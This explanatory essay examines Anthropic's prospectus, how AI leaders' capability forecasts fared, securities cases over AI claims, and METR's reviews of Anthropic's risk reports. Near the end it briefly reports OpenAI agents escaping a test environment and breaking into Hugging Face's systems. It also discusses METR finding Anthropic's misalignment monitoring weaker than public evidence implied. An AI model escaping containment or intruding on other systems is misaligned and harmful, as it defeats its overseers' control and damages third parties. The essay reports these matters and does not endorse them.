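Anthropic's growth slowed as the prospectus came out. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion (144%) from the first quarter to the second, and by $5.4 billion (47%) from the second to the third. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable gifts, fell from 19% to 15%.

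The original prospectus gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple of an earlier quarter's. Some readers accused the company of hiding a bad result, just as Grossman's apple buyers would suspect a seller who stayed silent. Mowshowitz thought the accusation unrealistic, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and anyone could calculate the revenue from the ratio. The amendment gave full results a week later.

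Leaks before the filing put revenue at $16.8 billion, close to the reported $16.956 billion. They were less accurate on profit, with Bloomberg giving an adjusted margin of 11% and Anthropic then reporting 15%. An earlier leak that the second quarter would be the company's first profitable one was correct, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter. The leak did not support the conclusion that Anthropic had become a profitable company.

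Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown partly on a period when customers found competitors' models better, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October's 14% rise in the run rate is consistent with that, but it is only one month of data. Three months of 14% growth would raise sales 48%, almost exactly the third quarter's disappointing pace.

Anthropic has reportedly projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, revenue would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that range, growing about 18% or 19% a quarter. That is well under half the third quarter's growth rate, so Anthropic's growth could slow a lot without missing the projection.

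Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193 billion or more at any of the growth rates it had measured from the prospectus. On the higher path, Anthropic would reach its 2028 projection a year early, as it did with the one for 2027. On the lower path, revenue would have to more than double during 2028 to reach it. Six quarters of history are too few to show which path is nearer the truth. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that growth would slow and added, in a passage quoted by IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Lawyers insist on such warnings, so this one would appear whether or not growth was about to stop.

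Investors took the optimistic side. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the shares sold above the prospectus range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Existing shareholders supplied only 23.6 million of the 825 million shares on offer, though they may sell more later.

### What the accounts leave out

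Before the prospectus appeared, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named gross margin as the figure to look for. It is still hard to determine. If all computing spending counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, before subtracting cloud companies' fees and the cost of support staff. The true margin on computing must be higher, since some of the computing was used for research, but how much higher depends on how the company divides that spending between research and serving customers.

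Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half, which would leave a margin of about 85%. The article also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure for the same period. The two costs add up to $12.1 billion, but Sacra's figures imply a total computing and infrastructure expense of about $8.9 billion. These figures can't all measure what their labels suggest, so an investor should not rely on the 85% margin. PitchBook's outside estimate of the margin was about 44%.

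Even an exact gross margin might make the business look more profitable than it is. Cape Fear Advisors notes that models released in the six months to 30 September earned more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. If a model sells well for only a few months, the company has to fund research on its successor to keep that revenue, and gross margin excludes this cost.

Accounts also show what customers paid, but give little indication of whether they will keep paying. Kahn reports that roughly 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. It had $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that one customer, the legal software company Spellbook,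 moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

Anthropic may end some of this revenue itself. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers whom it later found violating its usage policies, which comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Fried adds that some outside experts suspect much of it is distillation, in which a competitor queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. This revenue is real, but it doesn't show how much AI is worth to an ordinary business.

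The companies' accounts do not show their customers' returns. The closest measure is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic reports about 900%, meaning those customers were spending roughly nine times as much. Most could have left at any time, so their spending is better evidence of satisfaction than a long contract would be.

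Customers' spending on AI is weak evidence that it pays off. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of annual expenses could spend almost $10 million a year without its finance chief needing proof of a return. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity, though most were using AI.

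To reach $200 billion, Anthropic would need many customers to spend enough for the cost to matter to them. Axios already reported resistance in June, including from an executive who argued that some free models were as good "without the price tag". A company that decides AI isn't worth the money will do so from its own figures, and Anthropic's accounts will show the decision only after usage has fallen.

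## AI leaders' capability predictions compared with what happened

Anthropic's revenue forecasts are easy to score because the company now has to publish its revenue. No law requires anyone to publish how predictions about AI capabilities turned out. These predictions often don't define success, and their makers are often the ones who declare it. Scoring them fairly therefore requires the exact wording, the deadline, the outcome and the judge's name. The same rule should apply to predictions by sceptics and professional forecasters.

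### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a think tank audience that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He used "may" only for the twelve-month prediction. The deadline for the 90% prediction was 10 September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

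If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough measure, but the gap is so wide that a better measure would still show the forecast was wrong.

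If he meant Anthropic's own code, he was closer. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including scripts that staff run once and throw away would have raised the company-wide figure, perhaps close to 90%. Redwood's estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it either.

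Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of the company's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, though it believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models.

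Anthropic's later figures show when its own code reached the forecast level:

| Date | Months after the forecast | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | 18 | More than 90% of "contributions" | Anthropic |

The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the September one from the company's prospectus. On the most favourable reading, Amodei's prediction came true up to a year late. Redwood had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the original forecast, or until June 2026 at the latest, so its guess may also have been slightly too early.

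Individual engineers reached that point sooner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. An outsider who judged the whole company by its most enthusiastic user would have dated the average engineer's adoption months too early.

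Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that the figure of more than 90% comes from internal records no third party has verified. The prospectus also states that the average engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 90% of that code, each engineer would have written about 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which hardly fits Anthropic's description of engineers who increasingly direct and review. If engineers wrote no more by hand than before, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either Claude wrote far more than 90% of the lines, or "contributions" counts something other than lines.

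### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the work

The amount of code engineers ship is a poor measure of how much useful work they do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Anthropic measured the previous quarter in the same way, the amount rose more than fivefold in three months, and useful work is unlikely to have grown that much.

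METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists reasons the extra code may be worth less. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Much of the new code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also write code because it is fun to do with AI. Under one set of assumptions, METR calculated that AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. Anthropic itself estimated that the gain for its research and development as a whole was "well short of" a doubling.

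AI can write a large share of the code and still produce only a small gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and checking. If AI does 90% of the writing and creates no extra work for her, it frees 27% of her week. She can then do about 1.37 times as much work (1/0.73). That is in line with the 20% to 40% speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in autumn 2025, when Claude probably already wrote most of the merged code.

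Redwood read "three to six months" in Amodei's missed prediction as a best guess of four and a half months, which implies about a 65% chance of success by month six and a 35% chance of failure. The Redwood author estimates that they gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, an advantage of a little over one "bit". That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Redwood by about two to one on similar questions. However, the author had not published a probability beforehand, so part of the win depends on one reconstructed afterwards.

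### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In the same month as Amodei's talk, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Amodei's spoken prediction was looser. He gave it two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70% to 80% confidence, so his deadline could be as late as March 2029. Anyone scoring the prediction has to choose between the two versions.

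Redwood Research worked out what would prove Anthropic's written prediction wrong. It took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and most white-collar jobs that don't require a physical presence. The prediction fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In autumn 2025 the author put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. Anthropic had given no probability, so the author took its "we expect" to mean about 50%.

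Waiting until 2027 is unhelpful to anyone who has to act sooner. Redwood therefore took the timetable of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, and compressed it to 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027:

| By | What AI would usually manage inside the company | Speed of research engineers compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
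| June 2026 | Tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Not given |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research | Not given |

Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. A sudden breakthrough could produce powerful AI without them, so they test only the idea that progress would be fairly smooth.

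METR's July figure of 2.3 to 2.7 is not far below the June milestone, but Anthropic's figure, "well short of" 2, is far below it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that the company was still describing a partial handover in September. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that humans were still directing the development of its models in early November. Nothing in Anthropic's published account suggests that AI will do virtually all of its research engineering by the end of December.

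Sceptics have not predicted very well either. Redwood's author expected that AI might double the speed of research engineers by early 2027, and METR's estimate was already above that in July 2026. Progress in mathematics has been faster still. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had predicted only "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

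A miss on a bold forecast is weaker evidence against the forecaster than a hit would be in the forecaster's favour. For example, a listener might start with equal credence in Anthropic's 50% and Redwood's 6% forecasts of powerful AI by July 2027. If it has not arrived by then, the listener should put about 65% on Redwood's view of progress, since Redwood gave that outcome 94% and Anthropic 50%. If it has arrived, the listener should put about 89% on Anthropic's view.

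### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

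OpenAI therefore met its deadline, but it both set the goal and judged the result. When Altman announced the goal, "intern" was so vague that TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* had to speculate about what such a system would do. Altman said then that OpenAI would also "define what that means" for the 2028 researcher. A company that can define its goal late can nearly always choose a definition that its system meets.

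The definition does exclude some systems, such as one that could handle only an hour's work. But well-defined tasks under human direction are the easier part of research, and people still decide what needs doing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 workdays in OpenAI's evidence measure how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

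OpenAI also had more control over this goal than forecasters usually have over what they predict. It chose how much computing power to spend and which tasks to hand over, much as chip makers chose how many transistors to fit on a chip. Meeting the goal on time is good evidence that OpenAI can hit targets of this kind. That result would be better evidence about the 2028 goal if the company published the test now, before anyone knows whether its system will pass.

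### Jobs that stayed

Altman and Amodei also predicted how AI would affect employment. Altman warned in June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk. On 26 May 2026 he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, treats both men as having admitted error.

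That is fair to Altman, but Amodei's case is less clear. Rogelberg gives his old forecast as half of white-collar jobs, whereas the interviewer in a July 2025 transcript from The Singju Post (2025) put it to him as half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Amodei had allowed one to five years from May 2025, so his forecast runs to 2030. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them perhaps ten times as productive. This was a change of emphasis, since he had said something similar in March 2025. He said then that programmers would become more productive as long as AI left some parts of the work to them, but that AI would eventually take over those parts.

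Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a calmer message suited them. An alarming message had also suited them in a way, because it advertised how powerful the technology was. Motive can explain either message, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

Rogelberg reported mixed figures for spring 2026. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs in the year to May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those citing AI. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found that neither the mix of occupations nor the length of unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI had changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. Both measures are incomplete. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a count of layoffs misses people companies never hired.

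David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, had said since at least late 2025 that fears of an AI jobs collapse were overblown. He was right about the following months, but he based his argument on a century in which America kept creating new jobs, and no machine during that time could do most of what an office worker does. His forecast also had no date, so no one can check it against a deadline.

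Amodei's code forecast is the best example of why capability and economic effect need separate scores. In September 2025 he complained that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right that writing 90% of the code and replacing 90% of the engineers are different claims. But he had made the forecast while answering a question about jobs, so his listeners' confusion was partly understandable. Claude's share of Anthropic's code did pass 90%, later than he forecast, and the company still employs engineers. An investor who took the forecast to mean a 90% saving on salaries would have made a much larger error than Amodei did.

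### How outsiders scored

On the forum LessWrong, the writer jessicata collects predictions about AI each year and grades the old ones. Of eleven predictions about 2025, the latest review rated one correct, one partly correct, and nine wrong. Eight of the nine, including Amodei's, overestimated how fast AI would progress.

| Forecaster | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI would probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
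| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model would solve a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | AI would gain abilities that could cause a disaster costing billions or killing hundreds | Probably false |
| chatgpt21, an anonymous commentator | A score of 75% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test | Best score 37.2% |
| Gary Marcus | No system would solve more than four of a list of tasks he had agreed with Brundage | Correct |
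| jessicata | Some simple word puzzles would still defeat AI | False, AI solved them |

The reviewer warns that this is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. Eight out of nine therefore doesn't estimate how often forecasters in general expect progress too soon. The score also counts every miss equally. McLau was wrong about 2025, but another OpenAI model had solved such a problem by early September 2026. Musk's prediction had no agreed test and may never be clearly settled.

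Marcus was right about the tasks. One commenter argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do another of them, writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines, but even that would leave the total well under four. Marcus also put the chance of AGI within two to three years of March 2025 at "almost zero", and that period has up to fifteen months left. Other sceptics' predictions look worse. The review records a $1,000 bet over whether AI would have generated any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge. Litt has four years left to decide, but the person who bet against AI will struggle to argue that a Millennium Prize proof doesn't count.

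Professional forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave 8.6%, almost four times as high. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

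The institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, has made forecasts for 2030, mostly about AI use. According to jessicata, the panel expects AI to grow from 1% to 7% of American electricity consumption, and AI-assisted work to grow from 2% to 18% of working hours. It is too early to score these forecasts, but the results will show whether people who misjudged the speed of the technology can better predict how quickly companies adopt it.

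The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it scored 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The report grades its own predictions, but it leaves their original wording unedited and publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute the grades. This is a better arrangement than OpenAI's, although the graders have just as much stake in the results.

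The State of AI Report's misses resemble Amodei's. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That happened later than predicted, so the report scored it a miss. It also made the opposite error, predicting that investment in humanoid robots would tail off for lack of useful products. With half marks for partial hits, its predictions about industry, such as products and company behaviour, scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%, though the investment figure covers only four forecasts. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes a prediction that a freely available model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, which the Chinese company DeepSeek fulfilled within three months.

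These hit rates don't show whether the authors are better forecasters than Amodei, because forecasters can raise their hit rates by choosing safer questions, which the authors deliberately avoid. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold allow a fairer comparison because users give probabilities on the same question, which has a closing date and a rule for settling it. But these sites can score only predictions that somebody has turned into a question, and most of what executives say on podcasts never becomes one.

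### Why the field attracts optimists

Insiders could be wrong as a group even if none of them exaggerated. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argued in an older piece, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, that someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in a century. People in the field are therefore more optimistic than equally well-informed people who chose other careers.

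Suppose 1,000 equally knowledgeable students guess when AI will match humans, and their guesses spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, with an average of 2050. If only those who guess earlier than 2045 think the work worth doing, 375 of them join the field, and their average guess is between 2037 and 2038. A journalist who interviews all 375 will hear sincere answers, but their average will be more than twelve years earlier than the average for all 1,000 students.

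In a collection of published predictions analysed by AI Impacts, people working specifically on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, who in turn expected it sooner than people outside the field, though the samples were small. Since 2000, 29 of the 41 statements had come from AI or AGI researchers. Averaging them would therefore skew the result towards early dates, by roughly decades according to AI Impacts' estimate.

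AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap instead, since people who know more about AI might correctly expect it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, both specialists and superforecasters were too pessimistic about the Olympiad, but the specialists were closer. If selection had been the main influence on the specialists, they should have been too optimistic and the superforecasters more accurate. Adding decades to the specialists' forecasts to correct for selection would have made them much worse. One mathematics contest can't settle the matter for AGI, but it does count against applying such a large correction automatically.

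People whose forecasts came true are also more likely to be heard. Amodei said in 2025 that he and others at OpenAI had realised around 2019 that models would keep improving with more computing power and data, and had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. That prediction came true, which counts in his favour. But researchers who were equally confident in approaches that failed are less likely to lead a trillion-dollar company, and think tanks rarely invite them to recall their forecasts.

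### What insiders see first

Insiders use models before anyone else, an advantage they have even if optimists are more likely to enter the field. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September 2026 and announced the following Tuesday that a stronger, unreleased model had produced the Millennium Prize proof. For as long as the company had known about the proof before announcing it, its staff's talk of dramatic progress was partly a report of something they had seen. An outsider who discounted that talk as hype, or as the optimism of people who chose the field, would have been wrong.

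This advantage covers what the next model can do, and it probably lasts for months, until the model comes out. It helps much less in predicting how quickly people will use a model. Amodei's prediction of 90% had a deadline of only six months, well within the period when an insider should do best, but it depended on how thousands of programmers would work. For predictions about 2030, an insider is mostly extending trends that outsiders can also see, and her optimism can affect the answer much more.

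Anthropic's latest claim depends almost entirely on insiders' early view of AI development. According to Europa Press, the amended prospectus of November 2026 states that the company could imminently reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic bases this on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models, not current ones. The prospectus exposes the company to legal liability, which gives the claim some weight, but a sincere expectation would be hard to prove or disprove in court. Anthropic also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so even the company might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

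Some insiders have warned of a danger they see in AI. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, replied to such warnings that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits. Warnings of danger are easy to make, and they also imply that the product is powerful.

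Insiders' actions are harder to dismiss than their predictions. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the same period Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. A colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, so he probably meant what he said. His departure is weaker evidence that he was right, because the people who resign over a danger are the ones most worried about it.

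Anthropic's prediction of "imminently" has no deadline, so nobody can score it yet. Outsiders can't see the internal estimates behind it, and they will learn whether Anthropic has reached the threshold only if the company tells them or lets someone else check.

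## What happens when outsiders can inspect the claims

Companies can choose to show outsiders the evidence behind their claims, but the law sometimes forces them to. In the United States, investors who sue over a statement they allege is false can demand internal records once a judge lets the case proceed. The judge first has to decide whether anyone could prove the statement false.

### Magic and measurable advantages

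Lawyers call praise too vague to verify "puffery," and investors can't successfully sue over it. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025), written by lawyers at Fried Frank, describes a case against Upstart, which uses AI to assess loan applicants. A federal court in Ohio ruled that calling the company's AI model a "fairly magical thing" was loose optimism. But it allowed investors to sue over claims that the model had a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO credit scores and could "respond very dynamically" to economic changes. Upstart's loan records could show whether those claims were true. The court had not yet decided whether any of the statements were false.

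In a case still pending in November 2025, investors accused Innodata, a data engineering company, of promoting its AI expertise while cutting research spending, and called its AI platform "rudimentary software". Innodata replied that its phrase "state-of-the-art" was only puffery, in effect arguing that investors should not have relied on it. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, had made similar accusations in early 2024, so investors who waited for the court had gone well over a year without an answer.

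Forecasts have a separate protection, which Congress created in the 1995 act that opponents called a "license to lie". A listed company is generally safe from investors' lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from suing, and it does not cover private companies or statements in an initial public offering. An Amazon executive who predicts cloud demand on an earnings call therefore has this protection, but Anthropic did not have it for its prospectus.

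Buyers in a public offering can also sue the company over an important falsehood in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. But in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. Anthropic's statement that it could imminently see dramatically faster progress might therefore create liability if its own estimates suggested otherwise, but not merely because progress didn't speed up. Companies usually leave sales forecasts out of a prospectus, and investors hear them through other channels, where a false forecast is less risky for the company.

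### Cases about what the product did

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated AI claims, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done this, but kept making similar claims. Global Predictions had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not substantiate the claim. The penalties, $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, would not deter a company with billions at stake. The Delphia case also shows the value of a regulator's right to ask questions, since clients could not see how the firm used their data.

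In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but workers had to step in on the vast majority of them. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and weak finances.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, faced more serious charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC accused him of raising more than $40 million by falsely telling investors that AI completed purchases for the app's users. The prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero, because contractors, many of them in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. They also alleged that he restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the rate. An investor could have learned more from that dashboard than from using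 the app, which worked much the same whether software or a contractor placed the order.

These cases concern what a product did at the time, which is the easiest kind of AI claim to prove false. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions over five years, most of which included allegations of overstated AI capabilities. Weiner, who heads a law firm's securities litigation practice, sees newer disputes shifting to whether AI that does exist improves a company's margins or revenue. That question is much closer to the ones AI investors care about, but it is harder to settle because a company can use AI exactly as it described and still gain little from it.

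### Why careful speakers stay vague

The law encourages executives to be honest about facts that someone can check, but it also gives them a reason to avoid stating those facts. Suppose a specific claim, such as "our model halves loan losses", would add $50 million to a company's value, while calling the model "magical" would add $35 million. An executive who has tested the model thoroughly estimates a 2% chance that a lawsuit over the specific claim will cost her company $200 million. The expected cost is $4 million, so the specific claim is worth $11 million more to the company than the vague one. An executive who has done little testing estimates a 10% chance, which raises the expected cost to $20 million and makes the vague claim worth $5 million more.

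The threat of a lawsuit thus makes a specific claim a costly signal, which gives investors good reason to respond as they did in the 2003 study of earnings forecasts, where good news moved share prices only when checkable predictions came with it. Vagueness is weaker evidence against a claim than specificity is for it, because a cautious lawyer may remove the numbers from a true statement.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

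Judges and accountants can't easily assess an AI model, so some developers have invited specialists to do it. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models, using evidence the public could not see. In a March review, METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had withheld from a public report and largely accepted the reasons for withholding them.

In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model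 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the risk of misalignment, in which its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", an admission against its own interest.

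Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

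A reader of the public report would therefore have had roughly the right estimate of the risk for the wrong reason. The reason matters because if a model is safe only because it can't do much, its successors will be less safe as they improve, while good monitoring might protect against them too. An outsider who scored Anthropic's claim only as right or wrong would have missed this difference.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. That is evidence that the company tolerates criticism, but outsiders might not know about a review that a company vetoed.

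### A number just below two

Access made more difference to METR's view of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic told the public that the gain was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

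As with Japanese companies' confidential and public forecasts, the public statement was lower. A high figure in a risk report is both a boast and a safety warning, so a company has a reason to keep it down. Whether a company tends to overstate or understate a figure depends on the document's purpose.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

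METR had gathered much of its evidence on a longer visit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

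Part of that estimate comes from Anthropic's version of a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure across all developers is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores implied, which would exaggerate the recent jump. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

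Anthropic's staff gave a very different impression in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Their answers may be sincere, but personal speed is not the same as the speed at which the models improve. One researcher said that colleagues now test many ideas they would once have skipped, and many of those ideas may lead nowhere. A journalist who had interviewed only the staff could easily have reported the figure of 12, while METR, with access to the company's records, arrived at about 2.

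### What readers had to take from METR

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Verrecchia's model allows for withholding information for commercial reasons, but readers can't tell whether those reasons apply to each redaction.

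Partway through the visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation doesn't show that the result would have been embarrassing. But secrecy alone is a weaker explanation for the reversal because Anthropic was initially willing to allow the check.

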